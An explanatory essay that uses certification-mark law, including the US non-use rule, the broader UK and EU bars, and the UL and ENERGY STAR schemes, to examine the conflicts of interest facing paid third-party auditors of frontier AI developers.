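# Separating the Certifier from the Certified: Certification Marks and Paid Audits of Frontier AI Developers

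## Certifiers, auditors and the developers who pay them

A certification mark is a registered sign that goods or services from someone other than the mark's owner meet a stated standard. In the United States, the owner may not make or sell the goods or services its mark certifies. This non-use rule keeps a certifier, the body that decides whether something meets the standard and says so publicly, out of the market it judges. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now face calls to let outsiders judge their safety work, and six AI companies have agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. If a certifier may not use its own mark, what restrictions, if any, should apply to an auditor paid by the AI company it examines?

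The rule is only a partial answer because it covers what a certifier sells but not who pays the certifier. It helps to distinguish several jobs that people often speak of as one. A household appliance illustrates most of them.

### The roles behind one dishwasher

The US Patent and Trademark Office registers certification marks. Its *Certification mark applications* explains them using the example of a dishwasher that carries both the LG trademark and the ENERGY STAR mark. The LG trademark identifies the company behind the dishwasher, while the ENERGY STAR mark means that the dishwasher met energy-efficiency standards set by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The EPA owns the ENERGY STAR mark and does not sell dishwashers. LG is an authorised user, meaning it may display the mark because its product meets the standard.

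According to the status note in EPA's *ENERGY STAR*, the agency signed an agreement with the Department of Energy in March 2026 to move the programme there. An August 2026 plan covers the trademark, and the full transition is due by July 2027. The trademark's owner will still be a government body separate from the manufacturers.

ENERGY STAR's standard for dishwashers is public and short. The current version allows a standard-size dishwasher at most 240 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year and 3.2 gallons of water a cycle. The limits change over time, and ENERGY STAR's *Dishwashers for Partners* lists new versions taking effect in 2012, 2016 and 2023. An older machine with the mark may therefore have qualified under looser limits than a new one.

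A laboratory normally runs that test, rather than LG or the EPA. According to ENERGY STAR's *Certifying Products*, the brand owner picks the laboratory from an EPA-recognised list, then picks an EPA-recognised certification body, which reviews the results and sends the product's details to the agency. The EPA oversees more than twenty certification bodies and more than 500 laboratories, by ENERGY STAR's count. Trademark law treats the EPA as the certifying organisation, but the certification body, whose client is the manufacturer, decides whether to certify each model.

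The manufacturer also pays. Certification bodies must give brand owners a transparent fee structure, and ENERGY STAR's *Conditions and Criteria for Recognition of Certification Bodies* (2015) describes the later retesting of products as "partner-funded", where a partner is a company that has signed up to the programme. The scheme therefore uses the client-pays model, in which the company under assessment selects and pays its assessor, even though the mark's owner has no part in the appliance business.

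Most of these arrangements are fairly recent. In 2010 investigators at GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, obtained ENERGY STAR certification for 15 bogus products, including a gas-powered alarm clock. The programme rejected only two of their submissions and never answered three others. At the time manufacturers mostly certified themselves. The EPA did not sell the kinds of products it certified, so the separation that the non-use rule protects was intact, but the mark still went to products that did not exist because nobody checked them.

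The EPA made laboratory testing and outside certification compulsory in 2011. IAF (2021), the International Accreditation Forum, presents this as a fix for a programme that was open to abuse, while noting no evidence of actual consumer fraud. The forum represents the bodies that accredit certifiers, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but GAO's alarm clock example independently supports much the same one.

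The controls now in place are meant largely to limit the manufacturer's influence over the result. Each year certification bodies retest a sample of products already on sale, and the manufacturers pay for the tests. Under ENERGY STAR's *Verification Testing Roles and Responsibilities*, the EPA may nominate up to half of the products, and the certification body picks the rest at random. The certification body obtains the units, preferably from a shop shelf, and may not let the manufacturer choose which unit is tested. If a product fails, the certification body must notify the EPA within two business days and may not tell the manufacturer first.

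The arrangement still has a gap because the body that organises the retest also certified the product, and a failure may embarrass it as well as its client. The EPA can audit the certification body's work and test products itself, but it does so at its own discretion.

### Who counts as a third party

The standard vocabulary for this kind of work comes from two international standards organisations, in ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020). It sorts assessments by the assessor's relation to the thing under assessment:

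- A first-party assessment comes from the person or organisation that provides the thing, or that is itself the thing under assessment. A developer that tests its own model is doing this.
- A second-party assessment comes from someone with a user's interest, such as a purchaser. Perhaps surprisingly, ISO/IEC also puts regulators who protect consumers in this group.
- A third-party assessment comes from someone who is independent of the provider and has no user interest.

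ISO/IEC counts an assessment as first-party when the assessor acts on the company's behalf and under its control, even if the assessor is an outside consultant. The categories do not depend on who signed the contract, so a fee from the developer does not by itself make an audit first-party.

Being paid by the company it certifies does give a certifier a financial interest, however. A training slide from NIST, the US government's standards institute, describes third parties as having no stake in the dealings between seller and buyer, but adds in brackets that "they do have a financial interest in the conformity assessment". An appliance tester, for example, wants LG's business again next year, even though it has no stake in whether LG's dishwasher sells.

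ISO/IEC distinguishes independence, which is freedom from another's control or authority, from impartiality, which is objectivity about the outcome and can mean freedom from bias or from conflicts of interest. An AI auditor could be independent but not impartial if it took no orders from the developer but softened a finding in the hope of a renewed contract. It also seems possible for an auditor to be impartial but not independent, if it had no wish to please anyone but worked under a contract that let the developer decide what it sees and publishes. How much control of this kind makes an audit effectively first-party is a matter of judgement, and is likely to be contested for AI audits.

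Real schemes also mix the categories. Under ENERGY STAR, a manufacturer may test a dishwasher in its own laboratory if a certification body has enrolled that laboratory in one of two supervision programmes. In the stricter programme, for laboratories without accreditation, the certification body must check all critical aspects of the test and witness the final data collection. In the lighter one, it may watch fewer tests as its confidence grows, but it must still audit the laboratory on site at least once a year. In both, the certification body takes full responsibility for the results. A similar arrangement may suit AI, where the developer holds the model and the computers that run it. An auditor could accept tests that the developer ran, provided that the auditor watched them and took responsibility for the results.

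### Certification, audit and model evaluation

"Audit" has become a loose word in discussions of AI, and people use it for at least three activities that produce different things.

Certification has a pass-or-fail outcome. Standards Portal, a reference site on standards and trade, defines it as a third-party attestation that a product, process or person has met specified requirements. A manufacturer cannot certify its own goods in this sense and can only issue a supplier's declaration of conformity, which is roughly what alarm clock makers did before 2011.

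ISO/IEC defines an audit as a process for obtaining relevant information and evaluating it objectively to determine the extent to which specified requirements are fulfilled. The requirements have to exist before the audit starts. The audit ends in a report, in which the auditor can say that a company met most of its commitments but missed two. A third-party audit is one done by a body that is neither the developer nor its customer.

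A model evaluation tests what a model can do, such as whether it can find exploitable flaws in software. It is closest to what ISO/IEC calls testing, which means determining a characteristic according to a procedure, and it needs no pass mark. For the dishwasher, measuring its energy use at 230 kilowatt-hours a year would be a test, and comparing that figure with the limit of 240 and granting the mark would be certification. An auditor might check whether the factory still builds the same machine that the laboratory tested.

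A skilled evaluator can study a model for a month without learning whether the developer protects it from theft, or who inside the company has the authority to overrule a safety decision. Establishing these facts about the organisation requires an audit.

Accreditation is a formal finding by a higher body that a certifier is competent and impartial. Every ENERGY STAR certification body must stay accredited to ISO/IEC 17065, an international standard for product certifiers. The laboratories have a separate standard, ISO/IEC 17025, as IAF explains.

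Outsiders want audits of frontier developers because much of the evidence for their safety claims is not public, including evidence about how they secure their most advanced models and use them internally. In early December 2026, there was no generally recognised certification mark for the safety of frontier models. A customer or legislator who wants assurance has to rely on the developer's own statements and on whatever evaluations and audits it has allowed.

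### Three conflicts of interest

People who say an auditor "isn't independent" may be making any of three complaints, and a remedy for one may not address the other two.

A certifier might sell the same kind of product that it certifies. If a frontier developer launched a safety mark, awarded it to its own models and offered it to competitors on application, it would have an obvious reason to judge its own models more leniently than theirs. The non-use rule addresses this conflict. An applicant whose certification mark is already in use must declare to the USPTO that it does not produce or market the goods or services the mark covers, except to promote the certification programme or the goods that meet its standards.

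A certifier may take its fee from the party it judges. ENERGY STAR certification bodies ordinarily do, and the non-use rule does not prevent it. *Certification Marks Under the Law*, a guide from the legal information site Justia, lists four duties of a mark's owner: to set standards, to stay out of the certified market, to use the mark only for certifying, and to apply the standards without discrimination. None of them concerns where the owner's income comes from. Justia labels the duty to stay out of the market "objectivity", but this overstates its effect, since a certifier with no products of its own can still be anxious to keep a client.

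The certifier may also advise the party it judges. A firm that helped a developer design its safety procedures and audited them a year later would be assessing its own work. It might also earn more from the advice than from the audit. The non-use rule does not cover this case either, because advising a manufacturer is different from making or selling the product.

These conflicts often occur together, but each can occur alone. A rival developer that evaluated a competitor's model free of charge would have a commercial interest in the result but no fee to protect. A specialist audit firm with no models to sell and no consulting arm would still depend on its clients for revenue. A publicly funded institute that coached developers before assessing them would have only the conflict that comes from advising them. Banning certifiers from the product market would address only the rival's conflict.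 The audit firm's conflict calls for changes to how auditors are paid, and the institute's calls for limits on the other services they may provide.

In the dishwasher example, the trademark rule binds the owner of the mark, the EPA, which is a government agency and does not depend on LG's business. If the rule were applied literally to AI, a private firm paid to audit a frontier developer would be in the position of the certification body, one level below the owner. The safeguards on that body's relationship with its client come from the ENERGY STAR programme's conditions and are not required by trademark law.

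### Five checks for an audit scheme

Anyone who designs or judges an audit scheme for frontier AI can put these questions to it, in this order:

1. Who may certify? The non-use rule bears most directly here, on whether a company that sells AI models may also pass judgement on such models.
2. Against what standard? A dishwasher has a limit in kilowatt-hours. An auditor may have only the developer's frontier AI framework, a document in which the company itself sets out how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks.
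3. Who chooses and pays the auditor? The developer can do both, or someone else can take over the choice, the payment or the two together.
4. Who supervises the auditor? Some body has to be able to recheck its work and to remove it from the market if the work is bad.
5. Who controls access and publication? An auditor can report only on what it was able to see, and a developer with a veto over the report can keep even that from the public.

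## What the ban on using one's own certification mark forbids

US law defines a certification mark as one "used by a person other than its owner", so the ban on using one's own mark is part of the definition. The U.S. Code (2010) lists regional origin, material, mode of manufacture, quality and accuracy among the things a mark may certify, and also allows marks showing that union members did the work. A mark attesting to how a developer trained or tested a model would probably qualify. But if the developer put its own mark on its model, the mark's owner and user would be the same company, and the mark would work as an ordinary trademark.

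The ban is harder to apply when a developer certifies only its rivals' models, sets up a subsidiary to do the certifying, or joins other developers in an association that owns the mark. Whether the ban covers these arrangements depends on the country and the exact wording of the rule.

### Ground (B) and the 1998 amendment

US law enforces the rule through cancellation. The U.S. Code's *Cancellation of registration*, which is section 1064 of the title on trade, has a paragraph (5) that applies only to certification marks. A registration is open to cancellation if the owner:

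- (A) does not control the use of the mark, or cannot legitimately do so;
- (B) makes or markets any of the goods or services that carry the mark;
- (C) lets people use the mark for purposes other than certifying; or
- (D) discriminates by refusing to certify someone who meets the standard.

Ground (B), the non-use rule, covers "production or marketing", so a shop that owned a certification mark and sold dishwashers carrying it would break the rule even if the shop made nothing. The word "any" means a single product is enough. The ban applies only to goods and services that carry the mark, so an owner may run other businesses as long as the mark stays off what it sells.

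Those other businesses can be closely related to the certified goods. According to the TMEP's *Service Marks, Collective Marks, and Certification Marks*, a chapter of the manual that USPTO examiners follow, a magazine publisher may certify products advertised in its pages. A manufacturer of wood preservative may certify wood that other companies have treated, and the certification may include that they used its preservative. In that case, the certifier makes a sale whenever someone qualifies for the mark. By the same logic, a company that sells monitoring software for AI systems could own a mark for models that run its software. It would not sell the certified models, but it would have a strong commercial interest in how many models qualified.

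In October 1998, Congress clarified that the owner of a certification mark may use it to promote the certification programme and the goods and services that meet its standards, as long as the owner "does not itself produce, manufacture, or sell" certified goods or services under the identical mark. Without this amendment, the ban on marketing certified goods, if read literally, might have applied to a certifier that ran advertisements encouraging shoppers to look for its mark.

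The EPA can therefore encourage people to buy ENERGY STAR dishwashers without risking the mark's registration. A private certifier of AI models could likewise advertise its clients' certified models. It would have no models of its own to sell, but it would be praising the companies it is supposed to judge, and nobody would have a reason to object under ground (B).

### How tribunals have treated owners who use their own marks

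Most of the decisions come from the Trademark Trial and Appeal Board, the USPTO's internal tribunal, and largely concern whether an owner can use the same sign both to certify others' goods or services and to identify its own. The clearest refusal is *In re The University of Mississippi* (1987). The university wanted to register its seal as a certification mark showing that a graduate had completed the requirements for a degree. It had filed the required statement that it did not market the services being certified. But the samples it submitted were gold seals on its own diplomas, and the Board concluded that the university was identifying its own teaching rather than certifying anyone else's goods or services. The university had also offered to license the seal to makers of merchandise, which the Board considered another use inconsistent with certification.

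A developer that tested its own model and put a "certified safe" seal on the result would be in much the same position as the university. Even if the testing were rigorous, as the university said its own was, the seal would not be a certification mark.

The Board is more lenient with owners who sell one thing and certify another. In *In re Monsanto Co.* (1978), it held that a company may sell goods and also run a certification programme if it uses "separate and distinct marks" for the two. In one of the Board's examples, Du Pont could use "Teflon" alone as a trademark for synthetic fibres and sheets, and "TEFLON Du Pont approved finish" to certify products made with them.

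The Trademark Trial and Appeal Board applied this reasoning in *In re 88Open Consortium Ltd* (1993). The consortium, an organisation of electronics vendors, already had six registrations for the name 88OPEN, covering technical manuals, promotion of vendors' interests and membership. It then applied to register "88OPEN COMPATIBILITY CERTIFIED", in a design resembling a seal, to certify that products met its technical specifications. The examiner refused registration, partly because the certification was too close to the consortium's other activities. The Board reversed the decision. It saw nothing strange in certifying within one's own field ("A company that sells computers is hardly going to be certifying dairy products"), and it thought consumers would recognise the new sign as a certification mark.

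*In re Florida Citrus Commission* (1968) is a standard citation for the limits on owner use. The Board cited it in the Mississippi case for the point that an owner may not license a certification mark in a way that benefits the owner as a trademark would. The Federal Circuit cited it in *Midwest Plastic Fabricators, Inc. v. Underwriters Laboratories Inc* (1990) for a similar point, that a registration can be cancelled if the owner also allows people to use the mark as a trademark. The court was discussing ground (C), use for purposes other than certifying. That ground overlaps with the ban on owner use when an owner sells its own goods under the mark, since the mark then identifies a seller as well as certifying a quality.

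In the 1990 case, a maker of plastic fittings tried to cancel two marks belonging to Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a product-safety certifier. It argued that UL was not certifying anything, because manufacturers attached the labels themselves and declared that their products complied. The Federal Circuit rejected this argument because who attaches a mark does not determine what the mark is for, and the statute does not require the owner to carry out the tests. An AI certifier could therefore let a developer display the mark, and even rely on tests that somebody else ran, without breaching the rule against using a mark for purposes other than certification.

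Successful cancellations on ground (B) are hard to find. *Running Like Clockwork* (Heavner, 2013), a trademark lawyer's review of the case law, reports that most challenges to certification marks accused the owner of failing to control the mark, and that most of those failed. Heavner expects ground (B) to matter little in practice because most certifiers are trade organisations or testing laboratories, which do not make the products they certify. The carmaker FCA did raise ground (B) in a later dispute over the Bluetooth marks, *Bluetooth SIG v. FCA US*, but the court noted that FCA relied on a single sentence from the UL case, which had concerned a different ground.

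Few cases have been decided, and the reason is unclear. The rule may work so well that hardly anyone breaks it, or challengers may rarely have both the knowledge and the motive to bring a case. With so few decisions, the outer limits of ground (B) are less settled than its wording suggests.

### The wider bar in the UK and the EU

Under paragraph 4 of Schedule 2 to the UK's Trade Marks Act 1994, the owner of a certification mark may not carry on a business that supplies goods "of the kind certified", whether or not those goods carry the mark. *Certification and collective marks*, the Trade Marks Registry's guide to its own practice, applies the ban to services too, which matters for AI because developers mostly sell access to their models as a service. The EU has a very similar rule. Under Article 83(2) of Regulation 2017/1001, anyone, including a public body, may apply for an EU certification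 mark unless their business supplies goods or services of the kind certified.

Suppose a dishwasher manufacturer creates a mark for quiet machines. It awards the mark only to other manufacturers and sells its own dishwashers without it, under a different brand. In the United States this is probably allowed, since the company does not make or sell any machine that carries the mark. In the UK and the EU the company cannot validly hold the registration, because it is in the dishwasher business.

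The US half of the example needs the word "probably" because the cases the Trademark Trial and Appeal Board has approved involve businesses related to the certified goods, such as coatings and coated products, not direct competitors. In the Mississippi decision, the Board also described the owner of a certification mark as selling neither the goods nor the services it certifies, which could support a stricter reading. But the text of ground (B) and the reasoning in *Monsanto* point towards allowing the arrangement in the example.

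The difference matters because the manufacturer in this example has a conflict of interest. It could set a noise limit that its strongest rival does not meet, or delay a rival's application. The duty not to discriminate gives some protection to a rival that meets the standard, but it does not help one that fails a standard written to exclude it. The UK and EU rules remove the conflict by barring the manufacturer from the role of certifier.

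The wider bar still depends on how someone describes the "kind" of goods. The UK registry objects when the applicant also owns an ordinary trademark for identical goods or services, but not for merely similar ones. A developer of general-purpose chatbots might apply for a certification mark covering only "AI systems for medical diagnosis" and say it does not supply such systems. Whether a court would accept this is uncertain, particularly if hospitals were using the chatbot for diagnosis. A rule for AI audits would need to define the kind broadly enough to cover all competing models.

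### Declarations and challenges

Trademark offices mostly rely on the owner's own statement that it stays out of the certified market. In the US, official guidance is inconsistent on whether the applicant must swear to this statement. For marks already in use, the USPTO's public guide lists it among the statements that the applicant must verify in an affidavit or signed declaration. Under the TMEP, the statement does not need verification, and an examiner may add it to the application by amendment. Applicants must still verify that the facts in the application are true, so a false statement in the original application would carry some risk under either reading of the rules.

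Examiners accept the statement unless something in the file contradicts it, as the university's diplomas did. They also search the register for the applicant's other marks. According to the United States' *Certification and Collective Marks Formalities* (2009), a submission to the World Intellectual Property Organization, an applicant that has registered the same sign as a trademark for the same goods must give up that registration before the certification mark can proceed. The record must also show that the applicant no longer uses the sign as a trademark.

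The UK procedure is similar, but objections arise in more cases. An applicant that owns any ordinary trademark for identical goods or services faces an objection, even if the two signs look nothing alike. It can overcome the objection just by stating that it does not trade in those goods or services, and it may keep the trademark. The registry does not investigate the applicant's position in the market. It asks most applicants to show that they are competent to certify, but a long history in the field is often enough. It rarely questions an established trade body or government department.

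After registration, enforcement depends on someone bringing a challenge. In the United States, anyone who believes the registration damages or will damage them may petition to cancel it. Many objections to an ordinary trademark expire after five years, but a petitioner may raise ground (B) at any time, even if the registration is old enough to be legally "incontestable". The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection and competition agency, may also apply for cancellation and pays no fee. Heavner notes that a company sued by the owner for misusing the mark can raise the same ground in its defence. In the UK, a third party may ask for a declaration that the registration was invalid from the start, or for revocation if the owner began trading in the certified goods after registration.

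Under UK law, the transfer of a certification mark also has no effect until the registrar consents, and the new owner must meet the same requirements as the original applicant. The registrar could therefore refuse consent if a certifier tried to sell its AI safety mark to a developer. It is less clear that this check would apply if the developer bought the certifying company itself, since the mark would stay with the same legal owner.

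An owner that violates the ban can lose its registration of the mark. Section 1064 imposes no fine, and it does not require the owner to withdraw certificates or compensate people who relied on them. Losing the registration could be devastating for a certifier whose main asset is its mark, but it might only embarrass a frontier developer with large revenues from its models.

Relying on challengers also seems risky for AI. The most likely petitioner is a rival that the certifier has refused to certify or treated badly. If the leading developers all supported the same lenient mark, none of them would have much reason to complain. Outsiders might not know that a breach had occurred, and they might struggle to show that the registration damaged them.

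### Subsidiaries and trade associations

The US and UK rules both refer to the owner of the mark, without mentioning its subsidiaries or parent company. The test in the 1998 amendment is whether the registrant "itself" makes or sells the goods. The UK registry asks applicants to confirm that authorised users, not the applicant itself, provide the certified goods or services.

In the US, it probably matters which company in a group owns the mark. Suppose a parent owns it and lets a subsidiary put it on products whose quality the parent controls. The TMEP warns examiners about such arrangements, because a company that controls the quality of someone else's goods under a licence is usually using the sign as a trademark through a related company. An examiner who noticed this would have good reason to refuse to register the sign as a certification mark.

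The case would be harder if the subsidiary owned the mark and certified the parent's products. The subsidiary would appear to satisfy the wording of both rules, because it would make and sell nothing and would not control the quality of its parent's goods. But it would be judging the company that appoints its directors. A tribunal might treat the two companies as one, though the wording of the rules does not require this.

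Trade associations raise the same difficulty on a larger scale, and their ownership of certification marks is well established. Heavner describes a 2012 challenge to the Federation of the Swiss Watch Industry, a membership association that owns the marks SWISS and SWISS MADE for watches. An American watch company attacked the marks on five grounds and lost on all of them. It could not argue ground (B) because the federation itself did not make watches, and having watch companies as members did not make the rule apply. The UK registry describes trade associations and similar bodies as the normal applicants for certification marks.

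American film ratings have the same structure. The Motion Picture Association owns the rating symbols, such as PG-13 and R, as certification marks. Its members include Disney, Netflix, Sony Pictures and Universal, whose films it rates. Because the association is a separate legal body and does not make films, it can satisfy the wording of the non-use rule even though the largest producers in the market govern and fund it.

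The resulting conflict is more diffuse than when a manufacturer certifies its own product. The studios compete, so one may not want the association to be generous to another. But they would all prefer ratings that do not shut large audiences out of their films, and they might care less about how the system treats independent producers, who can also submit films for rating. The law does not require ratings, but most American cinemas refuse to show unrated films, so a producer outside the association cannot easily ignore a system that its larger competitors own.

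In the UK, an association that could not meet the certification rules could instead register a collective mark, which shows that goods or services come from a member of the association. The law on collective marks has no equivalent of the non-use rule, so the association may trade in the same goods as its members. The registry will refuse a collective mark that the public would take for something else. A badge reading "Member of the Safe AI Association" would correctly indicate membership, but many customers might still read it as a finding that the member's models were safe.

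### What the rule permits certifiers to charge

The four US grounds for cancellation do not mention fees. The UK registry requires the owner to set out any fees in the regulations that govern the mark, and it explicitly allows schemes to be run for profit. It checks that fees are proportionate and not so high that they keep businesses out, especially where the mark is an industry's de facto standard.

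The registry is thus concerned that a certifier might charge too much, not that it might depend on its clients. Disclosing a fee schedule helps a little with that dependence, since outsiders can see how much the certifier earns from each certificate. But a certifier could publish its prices, charge everyone the same and still earn most of its income from one large client without breaching the non-use rule in any of the three jurisdictions.

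### Applying the rule to AI developers and their auditors

The table applies the wording of the rules to five possible owners of a safety mark for frontier models. It covers only whether the owner sells what it certifies, not the other conditions for registration.

| Proposed certifier | US rule | UK and EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| A developer that puts the mark on its own models | Excluded | Excluded |
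| A developer that certifies only rivals' models, under a mark it does not use itself | Probably allowed | Excluded |
| A developer's subsidiary that supplies no models | Not excluded by the wording | Not excluded by the wording |
| An association of developers that supplies no models | Allowed | Allowed on the wording |
| An independent audit firm paid by the developer | Allowed | Allowed |

The UK and EU version is the better model for AI audits. Frontier developers compete closely, and an auditor needs access to confidential information about how a company trains, secures and uses its models. A developer that audited a competitor could learn its secrets as well as judge it harshly. The US version would allow this as long as the developer kept the mark off its own products.

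Even the wider version has gaps that a drafter would need to close. It would cover a cloud company that sells access to other developers' models, since the company supplies models even if it trains none. An investor with a large stake in a developer would fall outside it, because owning shares is not supplying models; the financial-interest bans in some AI laws address this kind of tie. The drafter would also need to expressly include subsidiaries, parent companies and associations controlled by developers. Excluding associations might be the most controversial change, because developers have much of the relevant expertise and the exclusion would overturn a common practice in other industries. A compromise might let an association help write the standard but leave decisions about individual developers to someone else.

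The independent audit firm passes under every version, however large its fee and however free the developer is to replace it next year.

### The objection that this is only trademark law

A trademark lawyer might reply that this expects too much of the rule, which exists to keep the meaning of a mark clear and was never a general law about the independence of auditors. This is a strong objection. The United States gave the World Intellectual Property Organization the same explanation, that the public will not know what a mark means if its owner uses it both to identify its own goods and to certify other people's. This is why the US rule depends on whether the marks are the same. A company that sells under one name and certifies under another doesn't confuse the public about what either mark means, even if it has a strong incentive to treat its rivals unfairly.

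The rule also applies only to people who want a registered certification mark. An auditor that writes a report on a developer, without issuing a seal or logo, does not need one. Certification-mark law would not stop a developer from commissioning such a report from a company that sells its own models.

Besides keeping a mark's meaning clear, the rule may protect the objectivity of the standard. Heavner explains ground (B) this way, because objectivity suffers if the same company writes the standard and sells goods under it. The UK bar fits this explanation better than the one about confusion, since it excludes a competitor even when the competitor's trademark and certification mark look completely different. The Trade Marks Registry also sees a public interest in reviewing a scheme's regulations, because registering a certification mark may introduce an important industry standard.

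The objection is therefore right that nobody can apply the non-use rule to AI audits as existing law. A legislature would have to write an equivalent into a statute, or the organisation that runs an audit scheme would have to write one into the auditors' contracts. Either could attach stronger sanctions than the loss of a registration, such as removing the auditor from an approved list or refusing to accept its reports.

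## Published standards, and who writes them for frontier AI

Barring a certifier from the market it judges does little good if outsiders can't find out what it checks. The owner of a certification mark must therefore put a standard on record, control how businesses use the mark, and certify anyone who meets the standard. An auditor of a frontier AI developer may have only the developer's own framework to audit against, and the developer can rewrite it.

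### Filed standards and regulations of use

A US applicant for a certification mark writes a certification statement, a short description of what the mark certifies, which appears on the registration certificate. It also files the detailed standards that determine who may use the mark.

According to the TMEP, a word such as "quality" is generally too broad for the certification statement because the public cannot tell from it what the certifier checked. "Safety" would probably be too broad for a mark on AI models. The standards must also cover everything the application lists. An applicant that lists "olive oil" but has standards only for extra virgin olive oil must widen the standards or narrow the list. By the same reasoning, a certifier that tested only chatbots should not be able to register a mark for AI systems in general.

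The applicant can own the mark and certify against standards written by someone else, such as a government agency or a private research organisation.

The UK equivalent is called the regulations of use. The Trade Marks Registry requires the owner to explain in them who may use the mark, which characteristic it certifies, and how the owner will test for that characteristic and supervise users. The owner must also provide a way to resolve disputes in which an independent person or body makes the final decision. The registrar must approve the regulations before the mark can be registered, and anyone may inspect them once the registry has published the application.

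The two countries differ most in how they treat changes to a certifier's standards. In the UK, amended regulations have no effect until the registrar approves them. The registry first publishes all but trivial amendments, and third parties then have two months to oppose them. *The Unregulated Certification Mark(et)* (Fromer, 2017) describes a looser American procedure, in which the owner reports changes to its standards when it files its periodic declaration that the mark is still in use. The first declaration is due between the fifth and sixth years of registration, and the next between the ninth and tenth. A US certifier could apparently apply a new standard for several years before it appeared in the public file.

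Even an out-of-date record helps outsiders check a claim of certification. *Keeping Promises* (Heavner and Segers, 2025) describes a seller, Space Chariot, that was advertising its hoverboards as UL-certified by January 2016. UL did not adopt a safety standard for hoverboards until February and did not certify a hoverboard until May, so the claim could not have been true. If a developer announced that outsiders had certified its frontier model as safe, a customer would have no agreed standard to look up.

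### Reasonable control

A certifier can lose its registration if it does not control how others use the mark, but the statute does not define control. In the 1990 case about plastic fittings, the Federal Circuit held that the certifier must take reasonable steps, in the circumstances, to prevent the public from being misled. The court did not require absolute control because that would be impracticable.

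UL met this test easily. In 1987 it made about 438,000 inspections in some 38,900 factories and issued more than nine billion labels. The challenger, Midwest, pointed to counterfeit UL marks on a competitor's electrical conduit. But UL had responded by sending its own staff to inspect all of that company's conduit, rather than only the samples the registration required.

Midwest's expert also hit UL-marked plastic elbows until some failed. The Federal Circuit accepted that these results deserved little weight, partly because the expert had ignored the effects of age and sunlight, which make the plastic brittle. Midwest conceded that UL's standard for elbows did not require an impact test, so even a flawless experiment might have shown only that the standard was weak, not that UL had failed to control its mark.

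The Trademark Trial and Appeal Board was similarly forgiving in the Swiss watch case of 2012. According to TTABlog's *Precedential No. 3* (2012), the Board found some misuse of the word SWISS but not enough to justify cancellation. The watch federation monitored trademark filings, obtained sample watches and inspected watches that customs authorities had seized. Heavner thinks the federation might have lost if it had not kept such good records of this work.

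The duty still has some force. Fromer mentions a MADE IN USA certification that failed the control requirement because the certifier did not oversee where the goods came from. Certifiers can also withdraw a mark without proving that a product has become worse. Heavner and Segers recount that USA Halal, which certifies meat, revoked one company's certification after the company failed to supply the required monthly production reports, and that a court then ordered the company to stop using the mark. An AI audit scheme could adopt the same rule and revoke the certificate of any developer that stopped sending information to its auditor, even if nobody could show that the developer's models were unsafe.

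### The duty to certify anyone who qualifies

Heavner reads the US duty not to discriminate between applicants as a ban on secret or subjective criteria. The duty does not let a challenger attack the standard itself.

The American watch company in the Swiss case tried to do this. To count as Swiss, a watch needed a Swiss movement, and the maker had to put the movement in its case and carry out the final inspection in Switzerland. The company argued that the last two requirements were unnecessary. According to TTABlog, the Board replied that the duty does not depend on whether it or anyone else "likes the standards, or sees the need for them". The federation only had to certify every watch that met the standards, and the company had no evidence that the federation had refused one.

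Courts also largely let the certifier decide whether a product complies. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit describes a false-advertising case in which Board-Tech sued Eaton for displaying the mark for UL 20, one of UL's standards. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the mark "signifies only that the product has been (and continues to be) certified by UL". Board-Tech lost because it alleged that Eaton's claim was false but didn't allege that UL considered it false.

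A developer with a valid safety certificate might be similarly hard to challenge under these rules. A critic could show that the certifier had ignored its own standard or treated two developers differently, but showing that the standard allowed dangerous models to pass would not help.

### Vague standards and the Jezebel restaurant

Fromer argues that the law requires too little of the standard, because certifiers can file a few general words, keep the real criteria to themselves and then exclude businesses they dislike. Her main example is Jezebel, a kosher restaurant that opened in Manhattan in 2012 under a local rabbi's certification. It later sought the OU mark of the Orthodox Union, the largest kosher certifier in the United States.

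The Orthodox Union objected to the restaurant's name, which belongs to a wicked princess in the Bible, but had no complaint about the food. It offered to certify the restaurant under a different name, and the owners changed it to JSoho. The restaurant closed less than a year later, though it had also changed chefs and received mixed reviews.

The registered standard for the OU mark requires only that the organisation's rabbinical supervisors oversee the production of the goods and the provision of the services. That wording neither covers nor excludes a restaurant's name. But the Orthodox Union had told the public that its mark on packaged food concerned only the food, not the label. Fromer does not claim to know why it refused to certify a restaurant over its name. Perhaps kosher diners want a religiously suitable restaurant as well as suitable food, in which case the refusal was a sensible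 use of a flexible standard. She argues that outsiders cannot tell. She finds similar vagueness in American film ratings.

A precise standard can also exclude people if its owner is free to change it. The Swiss watch rules once required Swiss parts to make up at least 50% of the value of a watch's movement, and the figure later rose to 60%. Some Swiss companies had wanted 80%. Supporters of a stricter rule said it would protect buyers, while smaller watchmakers that relied on cheaper foreign parts suspected it was meant to weaken them.

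Fromer does not want the government to write the standards. Congress ordered a national standard for organic food in 1990, and the detailed rules took more than a decade to arrive. Critics soon complained that they were out of date and did not match what shoppers thought "organic" meant. She prefers to regulate the certifier's procedures:

- Certifiers would disclose their tests in detail, and the trademark office would review them for clarity.
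- Businesses and consumers could comment on new standards and on revisions. The office might presume that a revision is harmful unless the certifier gives a plausible reason for it.
- Certifiers would publish their decisions, possibly with reasons, and allow appeals.
- The government would audit a random selection of decisions.

She would vary these demands with the type of standard. A certifier with exact rules could mostly publish those rules, while one that relies on judgement should do more to explain its individual decisions.

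Fromer worries mainly about certifiers excluding businesses. For AI, the greater danger may be that they approve too many. An auditor with only a few possible clients has little reason to reject any of them, and a requirement such as "appropriate safeguards" would let it accept almost anything. Her remedies seem to help with this too. If an auditor published its reasons, outsiders could see whether it had accepted from one developer what it had criticised in another.

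### How Underwriters Laboratories divided its work

At the time of the 1990 case, UL both wrote safety standards and certified products against them. Trademark law allows this, and it has some advantages, since inspectors who see products fail can tell the people writing the standards what to fix. But a certifier that controls the standards can also loosen them to attract business.

In 2012 UL moved its commercial testing and certification into a for-profit company, while the non-profit parent kept the work on standards. Since 2022 the standards body has been called UL Standards & Engagement and the testing company UL Solutions, which listed on the New York Stock Exchange in 2024. Other laboratories can also test products against UL standards, so a manufacturer can switch laboratories and still be tested against the same standard.

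UL's separation of standards-writing from testing is incomplete. UL Standards & Engagement owned all of UL Solutions before the stock-market listing and kept control afterwards. It therefore benefits when UL Solutions does well, and a new standard can create testing work. ENERGY STAR separates the two more thoroughly, because the EPA does not own the laboratories or the certification bodies.

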